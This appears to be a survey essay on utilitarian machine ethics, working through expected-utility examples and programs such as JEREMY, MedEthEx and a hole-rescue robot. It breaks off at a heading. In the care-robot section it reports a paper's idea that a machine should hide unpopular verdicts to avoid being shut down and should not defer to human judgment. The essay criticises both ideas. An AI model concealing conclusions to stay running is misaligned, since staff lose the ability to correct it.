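# Applying utilitarian frameworks to the moral decisions of artificial agents

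## What a utilitarian evaluation of a machine's decision requires

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare for everyone it affects, counting each individual's welfare equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its classic form between 1789 and 1907, with people and governments in mind. It belongs to a wider family of theories, consequentialism, which judge an act only by how good its consequences are or, in some versions, by how good the consequences are of something related to it, such as a general rule that covers it. Deontologists disagree because they think some rules bind an agent for reasons other than the good the rules do. Virtue ethicists look first to the agent's character.

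Researchers in machine ethics try to apply such theories to artificial agents, which are machines or programs that select actions in pursuit of goals with some independence from their makers. Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent, so even a chess program qualifies. Philosophers and novelists also write about posthuman agents, artificial or descended from humans, whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. For Slavkovik, a decision becomes a moral one when the agent considers the objectives and preferences of others as well as its own. Utilitarians have an unusually definite way to do this, which is to add up everyone's welfare.

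### The six inputs

Hooker (2020) points out in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that calculating the expected value of a choice requires knowing the available options, the possible outcomes of each, and the value and probability of each outcome. For a utilitarian, the value of an outcome is the welfare in it, so the evaluation also requires a measure of welfare, a rule for adding up the welfare of different individuals, and a list of the individuals who count.

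The standard formula for expected utility, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has it, is:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

A is an option, o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the value of that outcome. One multiplies each value by its probability and sums the results. The formula leaves open what U measures. A robot that maximised its owner's profit would fit it perfectly well and would not be utilitarian. To get utilitarianism, U has to be everyone's welfare taken together:

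U(o) = w₁(o) + w₂(o) + … + wₙ(o)

Each w is one individual's welfare in that outcome. The plus signs mean that these welfare values are added together, and the numbers 1 to n label the individuals whose welfare counts.

### A delivery robot on a pavement

For example, a delivery robot might be carrying a box of honey jars along a pavement when a suitcase tips over in front of it. The robot can brake hard, which will probably break the jars, or swerve, with a small risk of hitting the ankle of a woman walking alongside. The numbers are illustrative, and 0 means that everyone is as well off as before.

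| Option | Possible outcome | Probability | Welfare | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | Jars break | 0.80 | −10 | −8 |
| Brake hard | Jars survive | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve | Robot bruises the pedestrian's ankle | 0.05 | −100 | −5 |
| Swerve | Robot passes her safely | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Braking has an expected utility of −8 and swerving has an expected utility of −5, so the robot should swerve. The margin is thin, though, because the options tie at an injury risk of 8 per cent, and above that the robot should brake.

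Hooker lists three possible sources for the 5 per cent figure: what the agent believes, what people around the agent believe, and what the available evidence supports. For a robot, these can differ. If its software estimates the risk at 5 per cent but the maker's test logs support an estimate of 10, swerving scores −5 on the software's figure and −10 on the logs' figure, and −10 is worse than the score for braking.

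A utilitarian evaluation also requires a measure of how much better or worse each outcome is, because a ranking alone is not enough to decide between actions. Everyone may agree that a bruised ankle is worse than broken jars, but the decision still depends on how much worse. If the injury is valued at −200, the expected utility of swerving drops to −10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and a dry walk with free hands 10, taking it has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4.

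The right welfare figures depend on what welfare is. Hedonistic utilitarians measure it by pleasure minus pain, and preference utilitarians by how far individuals get what they prefer. The two measures roughly agree when the parcel holds honey. Suppose instead that it holds a sealed heirloom on its way to a vault, where nobody will ever open it. Breaking the heirloom causes no displeasure, so on the hedonistic measure braking causes no loss and the robot should brake. But the owner still wants the heirloom whole, so on the preference measure the loss can stay at −10, which favours swerving.

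The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* collects the main objections to both measures. Against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give its users a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Refusing to plug in does not seem irrational, so presumably something besides pleasure matters. Preferences can rest on mistakes, as when someone wants to drink a glass of acid because he thinks it is beer.

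Both also face the problem of comparing utility between people. A programmer who assigns −10 to the customer and −100 to the pedestrian must put these numbers on one scale. We can learn what one person prefers from what she would choose, but not whether her preference is stronger than a stranger's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares treating two people's utilities as equivalent to treating an A in differential equations as equivalent to an A in basket weaving. Philosophers have proposed many solutions but agreed on none.

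The next step is to add up the gains and losses across people. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, explains that on the usual utilitarian rule, improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount. Prioritarians, a closely related group of consequentialists, give extra weight to people who are worse off. If the pedestrian already lives with a painful illness and her losses count double, swerving scores −10 and the robot should brake. Average utilitarians divide the total by the number of people. This doesn't change the robot's decision on the pavement, because the same people exist whatever it does, but it can matter when a choice affects how many people there will be.

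The answer can also depend on who counts. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart defines act utilitarianism in terms of the welfare of "all human beings (or perhaps all sentient beings)". If the pedestrian has a dog and the evaluation includes all sentient beings, a 10 per cent chance of hurting the dog, at −40, lowers the expected utility of swerving from −5 to −9, below that of braking.

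The customer, the pedestrian and perhaps the dog are moral patients, beings whose welfare counts morally in its own right. A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong or, on stricter definitions, one that others can hold responsible for its acts. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* uses a strict definition, on which moral agency requires agency and also involves accountability. The sums above are the same whether or not the robot meets that standard.

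Some people will object to deciding by total welfare at all. The pedestrian never agreed to risk her ankle for somebody else's honey, and a deontologist may hold that a robot must not shift risk onto bystanders to save property, whatever the total. Such a rule is a deontic constraint, which forbids some acts even when they would produce more welfare. In the usual test case, which is harsher, a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. This would be instrumental harm, meaning harm done to some as a means to a greater benefit for others. Some utilitarians accept that the surgeon should kill the patient, and distrust our intuitions about so contrived a story. Others count a killing as worse than other deaths, which changes U but not the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this change fails if the five are dying because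 someone tried to murder them, since doing nothing then leaves five killings in the world instead of one.

### Bad luck, and rules for a whole fleet

Suppose the robot swerves and does bruise the ankle. The outcome is worth −100, whereas braking would have led to an outcome worth −10 at worst. Utilitarians who judge by actual consequences conclude that the robot did the wrong thing, while those who judge by expected consequences conclude that it did the right thing and was unlucky.

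The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a human parallel in which Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes and the teenager dies. Some philosophers who judge acts by their actual consequences call this blameless wrongdoing, because Alice acted wrongly but could not have known the bus would crash. An act can also turn out better than expected. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes a doctor who treats a chronic runny nose with a therapy that cures 1 per cent of patients and kills the rest. His patient happens to recover, so judged by actual consequences he acted rightly, though few of us would want him as our doctor.

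*Types of Utilitarianism* treats the two standards as compatible, since one identifies what a fully informed onlooker would hope for and the other how to choose without full information. This approach seems sensible for machines. A manufacturer deciding whether to keep the swerving software needs the expected figure, and can use actual results as evidence about the probabilities behind it. Over 1,000 such encounters, swerving should produce about 50 bruised ankles, a loss of 5,000, while braking should produce about 800 broken loads, a loss of 8,000. One bruise is very little evidence, but a hundred in 1,000 encounters would suggest that the 5 per cent estimate was wrong and that the robots should have been braking.

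The analysis so far is act utilitarian because it applies the welfare test to individual acts, in this case single swerves. Rule utilitarians apply the test to the rules that acts follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* gives the assassination of Abraham Lincoln as an example of an individual action and killing as an example of a type of action. A rule utilitarian would look for the rule that has the best consequences if delivery robots generally follow it. Those consequences include effects missing from the table, since many pedestrians will walk more warily once they learn that robots may dart sideways, and some may avoid the pavement. "Brake in a straight line" could therefore be the better rule even though swerving has the better outcome in this encounter.

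Act and rule utilitarianism differ less when the agents are run by software. Thousands of robots can run the same program, so choosing that program is a single act whose consequences include the behaviour of the whole fleet. An act utilitarian judging that choice would have to count the effect on pedestrians who become wary of the robots, as a rule utilitarian would.

### The standard and the method

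Suppose the maker settles on the braking rule, so the robot holds no welfare figures or probabilities and brakes when something comes within a metre. A utilitarian can still judge what it does by the total welfare test, which then serves as a criterion of rightness, the standard that determines whether an act was right, whether or not the agent used it in deciding. The one-metre rule is the robot's decision procedure, the method it uses to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this distinction to golf, where physics governs the flight of the ball but golfers do not solve equations before they swing. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should aim at the general welfare in every decision.

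Hooker argues that calculating consequences is a poor everyday method for humans. We often lack the information we need, and gathering it can take more time than the choice is worth, as with someone who walks to work for months while researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy. We also make mistakes when we hurry, and we are biased towards ourselves. And if everyone knew that others would lie or steal whenever they calculated that it was for the best, trust would collapse.

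Only part of this applies to machines. A computer multiplies quickly and accurately, and the robot has no personal stake to bias its calculation, although it can inherit the bias of whoever supplied its numbers. Missing information hampers it as much as it hampers us, and the wary pedestrians show that the problem of trust applies to it too. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that the appropriate procedure depends on an agent's capacities, so some machines should decide differently from humans. That is plausible, but calculation uses resources in machines too. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, ran three ethical algorithms in a model environment and found that the amount of computation needed depended closely on both the ethical theory and the design of the algorithm.

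A good procedure will sometimes produce wrong acts. In the honey encounter, the braking rule leads to an outcome of −8 when −5 was available, so by the act utilitarian's criterion the robot acts wrongly, even though it may be following the best rule for it. Hooker compares two procedures that each lead to 1,000 acts. The first produces 990 acts that are the best available and 10 disasters, while the second produces 1,000 acts that are all slightly worse than the best available. The second might well do more good, and it seems the safer choice for a fleet of heavy machines.

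*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) finds the same gap in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a reward signal. The learner, like a moral agent, has to distinguish what makes an act right from how it chooses its next step. The paper doubts that the two stay fully separate and recommends using utilitarianism both as the standard of rightness and as the method for making decisions. Most utilitarians keep these roles apart, a position known as multi-level or two-level utilitarianism. *Types of Utilitarianism* reports no known defender of the single-level alternative, which requires constant calculation. A machine that computed expected welfare before every move would be following this single-level approach.

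### Judging, building and describing

Calling a robot utilitarian can therefore mean several things. An investigator with the robot's logs can use utilitarianism to judge the swerve regardless of how the robot reached its decision.

An engineer can instead build the calculation into the software. Slavkovik, following the philosopher James Moor, distinguishes explicit ethical agents, which morally evaluate their own options, from implicit ones, whose designers have done the evaluating beforehand. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), lists seven works that draw on act utilitarianism and only one that draws on rule utilitarianism.

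An observer can also describe the pattern in a machine's choices. Suppose a robot with unknown software swerves whenever the injury risk is under 8 per cent and brakes otherwise. Its choices match those of an agent that maximises welfare and counts an injury as ten times as bad as a broken load. But the software might not contain any such numbers, and might only imitate human drivers.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, trained a small language model on 1,000 examples, half of which were answers to unsafe requests, revised by another model to fit a consequentialist "constitution" (a written set of principles). They then asked the model whether it would make various ethical statements. Even when the unsafe requests all came from one narrow category, the model agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than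 with deontological ones. This is good evidence about the views the model expresses, but it doesn't show whether the model weighs anyone's welfare when it chooses.

### Why machine ethics began here

Engineers already had most of the methods that a utilitarian evaluation requires. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes the standard model of artificial intelligence, in which a rational agent seeks the best outcome or the best expected outcome. Classic utilitarianism did not assign probabilities to outcomes, but expected utility fits it well, as *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) observes. Computer scientists routinely treat summed utility as social welfare, often without considering other conceptions of the social good. Slavkovik finds it unsurprising that researchers considered utilitarianism early on, since it turns a moral choice into a maximisation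 problem.

Impartiality was the other attraction. Della Foresta, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2020, calls consequentialism inherently algorithmic and expects machines to be more reliable and impartial than people at moral arithmetic. That is a fair expectation for the arithmetic itself. The honey case took four multiplications, which a machine will get right, but every dispute about the case concerned a number or a name that somebody had to supply first.

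## Programs that score acts by their consequences

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that collects names and numbers on a form and multiplies the numbers. The team, an ethicist and two computer scientists, started from hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the pleasure and displeasure it is likely to bring. They regarded it as the one theory that clearly tries to make ethics computable. The program is named after Jeremy Bentham, who had spoken of "moral arithmetic".

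### The form and the sum

JEREMY's user describes an act, names a person it affects, and rates the act's effect on that person as very pleasurable (which the program codes as 2), somewhat pleasurable (1), neither (0), somewhat displeasurable (−1) or very displeasurable (−2). The user then rates that effect as very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2), and repeats both ratings for every person and every act. JEREMY multiplies each pleasure code by its likelihood code, adds up the products for each act, and displays the act with the highest total. If two acts tie, both count as right.

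Suppose Ruth is choosing between a birthday party in her flat and a meal at a restaurant. The choice affects her, her friend Tom, and Mr Hale, who lives downstairs.

| Act | Person | Pleasure | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Ruth | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Party | Tom | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Party | Mr Hale | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Restaurant | Ruth | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Restaurant | Tom | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
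| Restaurant | Mr Hale | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The party scores 1.1 and the restaurant 1.6, so Ruth should book a table. If she then hears that Mr Hale will probably be away, she can change his likelihood to "not very likely". His −1.0 becomes −0.4, the party rises to 1.7, and JEREMY recommends the party.

That reversal is reasonable because Ruth learned something about Mr Hale, but the ranking can also flip when nobody has learned anything. Suppose Ruth has a spare concert ticket. Ana would find the concert very pleasurable but is not very likely to get there, which gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Ben would find it somewhat pleasurable and is somewhat likely to get there, which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so Ben gets the ticket. If the programmers had coded "not very likely" as 0.3, Ana would have scored 0.6 and got the ticket. The tipping point is 0.25, and "not very likely" could mean a probability above or below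 that. Coding "very pleasurable" as 3 would also give Ana the ticket. Doubling every pleasure code would not change any ranking, so what matters is the ratios between the codes, which the programmers had to choose.

The form is also too simple for some risks. It takes one pleasure value and one likelihood per person and counts any other outcome as zero. An operation with a 0.8 chance of great relief (+2) and a 0.2 chance of lasting pain (−2) has an expected value of 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, but a user who enters only the likelier result gets 1.6.

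Bentham also counted how long a pleasure lasts. A fuller version of the formula includes this:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The sum again runs over everyone the act affects. Suppose that both of Ruth's evenings last four hours, and that a sleepless night would spoil twenty hours for Mr Hale, who works an early shift. Even with his likelihood at 0.2, the party scores 6.4 + 2 − 8 = 0.4, against 6.4 for the restaurant. Under JEREMY's shorter formula, the party scored higher, 1.7 to 1.6. The fuller formula is closer to what a hedonist cares about, but the user must also guess a duration for each person and act, and these guesses can affect the result more than the others do. Intensity is capped at 2 but duration has no limit, so a year of mild pleasure outweighs five months of the worst pain on the scale.

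In *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, Rosenqvist (2020) defines the theory by the pleasure and pain an act actually produces, so by his definition JEREMY can only predict which act is right.

### At least as well as a person

Anderson and colleagues conclude that machines can follow hedonistic act utilitarianism as well as people can, and perhaps better, if they have the same data a person would need. An ideal program would do strict arithmetic instead of estimating as people do, treat everyone impartially, and consider every possible act.

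With that condition the claim is hard to dispute, but JEREMY has only part of the advantage. It multiplies without error and gives Mr Hale's figures the same weight as Ruth's, but Ruth enters both, and if she wants the party she may persuade herself that −1 is the right figure for him. It considers only the acts she types in, so it cannot suggest inviting him. Because her figures are rough guesses, the totals can also look more exact than they are, and a result of 1.7 against 1.6 gives little reason to prefer either act.

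### Why its makers gave it up

The team wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, cover every dilemma, be practical to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism could meet the first three criteria. Most ethicists thought it failed the fourth, because it can permit violating one person's rights to achieve greater total pleasure. The team's example was killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

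JEREMY would recommend killing one person to save five. If a user enters survival as very pleasurable and death as very displeasurable, both very likely, the five survivors contribute 8 and the victim −1.6, for a total of 6.4. Letting the five die scores far lower. Some of the problem comes from JEREMY's scale. Nobody can score below −1.6, so a killing that delights two onlookers also scores higher than doing nothing, by 1.6 to 0. A much lower minimum would correct that case, but JEREMY would still recommend killing one to save five, because five deaths outweigh one on any scale that counts lives equally.

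Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, also object on grounds of justice. What people deserve depends on what they and others did in the past, but in a theory of consequences only the future counts. If Ruth promised Mr Hale last month that there would be no more parties, JEREMY has no input for the promise, only for his displeasure when she breaks it.

A committed utilitarian can reply that the fourth test lets intuition overrule the theory without justification. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* partly supports this reply, arguing that the need for formality forces us to discard many intuitions that stand in the way of a coherent ethics. JEREMY does not settle this old disagreement, but it makes it easy to see what each side has to give up, since anyone who wants a different answer about the five has to specify a change to the formula.

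The team switched to the theory of W. D. Ross, who held that we have several prima facie duties, obligations that bind us unless a stronger one overrides them. Their later program, MedEthEx, gives advice about patients who refuse treatment. It scores the doctor's two options, accepting the refusal or trying again to change the patient's mind, from −2 to 2 on each of three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. The score on each duty still depends partly on the utilitarian measures of intensity, duration and the number of people affected.

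Anderson and Anderson stopped adding up the scores, and one of their cases shows why. A patient refuses an antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds, understanding that he risks some complications, though probably not severe ones. On autonomy, harm and good, in that order, accepting his refusal scores (2, −1, −1) and trying again to change his mind scores (−1, 1, 1). The sums are 0 and 1, so by simple addition the doctor should try again. According to Anderson and Anderson, medical ethicists would say that she should accept his refusal.

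Giving autonomy one and a half times its weight fixes this case, because accepting then scores 1 and trying again scores 0.5. But no set of weights fits all the cases. Let a be the weight on autonomy and h the weight on avoiding harm, both positive, and leave doing good at zero. When a patient refuses with full autonomy and faces severe harm, the ethicists' verdict is to accept. This requires the score for accepting, 2a − 2h, to exceed the score for trying again, −a + 2h, which means 3a > 4h. When the refusal is not fully autonomous and the harm is slight, the verdict is to try again, which requires h > a. These conditions can't both hold, because if h > a, then 4h > 3a.

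This supports Anderson and colleagues' claim that linear weights are not expressive enough. They instead used a machine learning program, which derived a principle from the right answers to four of the 18 possible cases that also covered the other 14: challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. Full autonomy is therefore a threshold, and a refusal that meets it is accepted however large the expected benefit of challenging it.

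However, the evidence for the principle is thin. The answers counted as correct came from one published discussion of such cases and from the team's own ethicist, and a utilitarian who thinks doctors should sometimes press a devout patient harder will reject them. Anderson and Anderson respond that machines should act only where ethicists agree. The pair have kept to the general approach, and in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson still holds that ethics is computable in principle and that no duty is absolute.

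### A utilitarian carer

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends utilitarianism against the Andersons in their own domain, medical care. It argues that human agents have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties as human agents, so they have this one too. To satisfice is to choose something good enough, taking into account the time and effort needed to gather information and calculate.

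EthEl and HedonMed are two machines for reminding an elderly patient, Edith, to take her medicine. EthEl, which the Andersons built as a prototype, follows prima facie duties. HedonMed is imaginary and considers only happiness. It gives weight to Edith's autonomy because feeling in control is a large part of a good life, but it would override her on the rare occasions when her welfare required it. When it lacks time or information, it uses rules of thumb, as the philosopher R. M. Hare recommended for people. The two machines would therefore behave much alike at first, but they would diverge as HedonMed gathered data, because EthEl stops calculating when a result contradicts a duty and HedonMed continues.

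How much this helps depends on what counts as good enough. The paper's test is strict, since an adequate act must make some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Ruth's restaurant passes this test, but her party fails. Killing one person to save five also fails, so the Andersons' objection would not apply to this kind of utilitarianism. But sending an ambulance through traffic fails too if it annoys one motorist, and nothing passes when every option hurts somebody, as in most dilemmas. Elsewhere the paper says that agents should prefer whatever has the best overall consequences, and it ends by saying that machines have a duty to produce the greatest good. Both claims describe ordinary maximising, so the objection applies again.

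The paper only briefly defends the premise that machines share our duties. It considers one extra duty that a machine might have, always deferring to human judgment, and rejects it because human judgment is prone to prejudice and bias. But a care robot might have other extra duties, such as telling a confused patient that it is a machine, keeping a record that staff can inspect, and letting a nurse switch it off. A human nurse has no duty comparable to the last.

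A utilitarian can answer that these are all ways of promoting welfare in a machine's circumstances, so the basic duty is the same. That seems right, but the premise then supports a much weaker conclusion. The nurse and the robot could share a criterion of rightness and still need very different decision procedures, and a programmer has to decide which procedure to install.

The argument against having the machine defer to humans is even weaker. HedonMed gets its starting values from human experts, so it inherits their biases. Whether it should defer depends on who makes more mistakes in a given situation, and a nurse who notices that Edith is refusing her pills because they make her sick may know something the sensors missed. According to the paper, HedonMed also has a decisive reason to withhold any verdict so unpopular that its users would shut it down. This is meant as a restraint, but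 staff would find it hard to correct a machine that hides its conclusions to stay switched on.

### One act, several judges

Other researchers have built programs that apply several theories to the same act. One, described by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) in *Embedded ethics*, compares results by preference instead of adding up their values. The designers list the facts that each decision would change, mark each fact as positive or negative, and state which facts are preferable to which. The utilitarian test approves one decision over another only if its good results are preferable and its bad results are less bad. Otherwise, the verdict is "undetermined".

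One program was tested on the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley would save five people on the track. The push is permissible under the program's utilitarian test but not under its deontological test, which considers only the nature of the decision. Under a third test, the doctrine of double effect, neither pushing the man nor doing nothing is permissible. The doctrine forbids using a harm as the means to a good, which rules out the push, and requires harms to be proportionate to the goods, which rules out letting five people die to spare one.

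Their own dilemma concerns a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher when the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. If the drone blocks the missile, it saves the civilians but is destroyed and leaves an ammunition factory exposed. If it carries on, it destroys the launcher, but the missile harms the civilians.

| Test | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
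| Utilitarian, no ranking of people and goods | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Utilitarian, people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how sets of facts are compared |

The utilitarian verdict comes only from the line that ranks people above goods. Bonnemains and colleagues introduced the ranking because lives and goods are hard to compare even when both have numbers, and they concede that it ignores magnitude. Under it, one sprained wrist would outrank the whole factory. The model also treats every effect as certain and leaves out any lives that depend on the factory's ammunition. The double effect verdict on blocking the missile is also odd, because it condemns the drone for using its own destruction as a means. The researchers themselves ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice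 itself for people.

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) applies the same general approach to lies. Its main case is a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist soldiers in the Spanish Civil War demand that Pablo tell them where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is in the cemetery. The program scores a killing as −4 and a lesser harm as −3. It computes the total for each answer twice, once from Pablo's beliefs and once from the facts.

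If Pablo tells the lie "he is in the cemetery", he believes the soldiers will search the cemetery, find nobody and come back to punish him, so the lie scores −3 on his beliefs. In fact they find Ramon there and kill him, so its actual score is −4. The other scores below follow if silence, or an answer that the soldiers don't believe, brings Pablo one harm.

| Pablo's answer | On his beliefs | On the facts |
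|---|---|---|
| The family's house | −4 | −3 |
| The cemetery | −3 | −4 |
| Madrid, escaping if the soldiers go there | 0 | −3 |
| Silence | −3 | −3 |

The expected-outcome test selects the Madrid lie, the only option that Pablo believes is harmless. The actual-outcome test also permits this lie, which turns out no better than silence because the soldiers don't believe it, but forbids the cemetery lie. The verdicts also depend on which options are included. When Icard and colleagues judge each statement alone, leaving out silence and escape, the expected-outcome test permits both lies because each has a better expected outcome than saying what Pablo believes is true.

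Small changes in the codes changed Ruth's result, but Pablo's verdicts would be the same even if a killing counted −400, because each total contains at most one bad event and only the order of the two values matters. A longer story would need better values, because with a death at −4 and a beating at −3, two beatings count as worse than a death. The word "expected" also overstates what the program does, since Pablo's beliefs don't come in degrees. If he gave the cemetery one chance in ten, that lie would score −3.1 by the usual formula.

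### Whose numbers, and whose pleasure

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips treats the function that evaluates situations as the ethical part of a consequentialist robot. Predicting an act's consequences is very difficult, but it is a separate task. In these programs, people wrote the evaluation function by hand. JEREMY's programmers chose the codes and its users pick among them, ethicists supplied the right answers for MedEthEx, and the designers of the drone and the lying prisoner chose the values themselves. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge personal judgment in the choice of sensors, the selection of facts, the labels "positive" and "negative", and every ranking, but they argue that a formal model at least makes it clear where each judgment enters.

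*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* sensibly answers the objection that the values these programs use can't be expressed as numbers. When a doctor asks us to rate our pain from 1 to 10, the question is annoying, but with some urging we usually give a number or a range. This supports putting numbers on one person's experience, since a patient who said 7 yesterday and 4 today is probably feeling better. It gives less support to adding her 4 to another patient's 7, and a utilitarian program has to add across people.

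Adding up the figures for Ruth's birthday assumes that one unit contains the same amount of pleasure for each person. Compared with the restaurant, the party is worth 0.8 more to Ruth, 0.3 less to Tom and 1.0 less to Mr Hale, so it loses by 0.5. Suppose that Ruth feels everything more intensely than the other two, so that each of her units contains k times as much pleasure as one of theirs. The party is then the better act if 0.8k is greater than 1.3, which is true when k is above about 1.6. Ruth's choices would not reveal k, because doubling all her figures does not change her preferences.

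JEREMY scores everyone's pleasure from −2 to 2, which in effect sets k at 1 for everybody. This is a reasonable policy, and it stops anyone from winning by claiming deeper feelings, but it is a decision about fairness, not a measurement of how deeply people feel.

People can often make rough comparisons between one person's suffering and another's, though, and many decisions need nothing finer. Parents judge which of two children is more upset, and nobody seriously doubts that a broken leg hurts one person more than a dull party hurts another. A program could repeat its sum over a range of plausible values for k and for the likelihood codes. It would recommend an act only if that act came out best every time, and would otherwise return the "undetermined" result that Bonnemains and colleagues allow. For Ruth, with k anywhere from a half to two, it would return "undetermined", and she would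 have to ask Mr Hale.

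## Robots that predict outcomes before they act

JEREMY's users had to estimate how likely each outcome was themselves. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) described a robot that made its own forecasts by simulating each of its possible moves before choosing one. They called the simulator a consequence engine.

### The robot and the hole

In the opening example, a person walks towards a hole in the ground while a robot stands nearby. The robot has four possible moves. For each move, the consequence engine predicts what will happen to the robot and to the person, and another program rates the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

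| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot makes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it makes the move that is least dangerous for the person, which here is ahead right.

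The robot's rule does not add the two danger columns. Adding them would lead to the same move here, since ahead right totals 8 and the others total 10 or 20, but the two methods can lead to different moves. Suppose a fifth move would send the robot into the hole and cut the danger to the person from 4 to 3. The robot would choose this move under its rule but not under addition, because the total is 13. If the robot feels nothing, a utilitarian has some reason to prefer the rule, because damage to the robot matters only through its effects on others, such as the repair bill. But the rule does not count those effects. A robot following it would wreck itself to make one person slightly safer, even if somebody else needed rescuing a minute later.

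The danger scale also mixes severity with probability, which the formula for expected utility treats separately. A low-speed collision scores 4 because it is unsafe but probably low-risk, and a likely fall into the hole scores 10, the same as a certain death. A robot using this scale could not distinguish a small chance of death from a certain sprain if both scored 4.

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* classifies the robot's ethics as consequentialist and gives a practical reason for the choice. A simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with deontological or virtue ethics. In *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, Winfield (2014) called the robot "minimally ethical" and did not expect an ethicist to accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

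### One rescuer, two in danger

The team tested the design on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the person. It could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual square with 60-centimetre sides. A tracking system supplied each robot's position, and the simulator ran on a laptop that communicated with A over WiFi.

The engine ran every half second. The simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of events in each half second. Winfield and colleagues used this to test about 30 possible moves for 10 seconds each. The moves were points on a grid around the hole and A's destination. Points closer to the destination scored better, and the engine penalised any point that would take A into the hole. When the simulation showed another robot heading for the hole, the engine gave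 a stronger score to points close to that robot.

When A was alone, it avoided the hole in every run, although the direct route to its destination led straight into it. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove close to H, and in every run H's collision avoidance then turned H away from the edge. A then went on to its destination.

The team then added another robot, H2, with H and H2 heading towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, A saved both robots 3 times, only one 16 times and neither 14 times.

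In the failed run that the paper describes, neither robot scored higher than the other as a rescue target. A tried to save both, missed them, and then turned around and continued to its destination. Its scoring method may help explain this. The score for approaching the destination was proportional to distance. If the score for approaching an endangered robot worked the same way, and H and H2 were 60 centimetres apart, then reaching H would leave A 0 centimetres from H and 60 from H2, while stopping halfway would leave it 30 from each. Both pairs of distances add up to 60, so the halfway point would score as well as a rescue, even though A would save neither robot there. The engine also restarted every half second without using its previous result, so A could abandon a target after starting to move towards it.

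Most of the successes were due to noise. The robots never started from exactly the same places at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them slightly earlier. A then went to save that robot and occasionally had enough time left to save the other.

On a utilitarian view, this dilemma is easy to resolve. Saving H and saving H2 are equally good, and either is better than saving neither, so either choice is right. A could have chosen at random, provided it then kept to its choice. Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between H and H2 but decided against it, because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. That caution makes sense if the choice is between a child and an adult, but when the two are alike, almost any tie-breaking rule is better than none.

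Another post on Robohub describes the consequence engine as a governor that rules out actions for the robot. This fits A's behaviour when it was alone, since the engine only ruled out routes through the hole. It fits the rescues less well, because the engine's scores then led A to move towards the robot in danger.

### What changed afterwards

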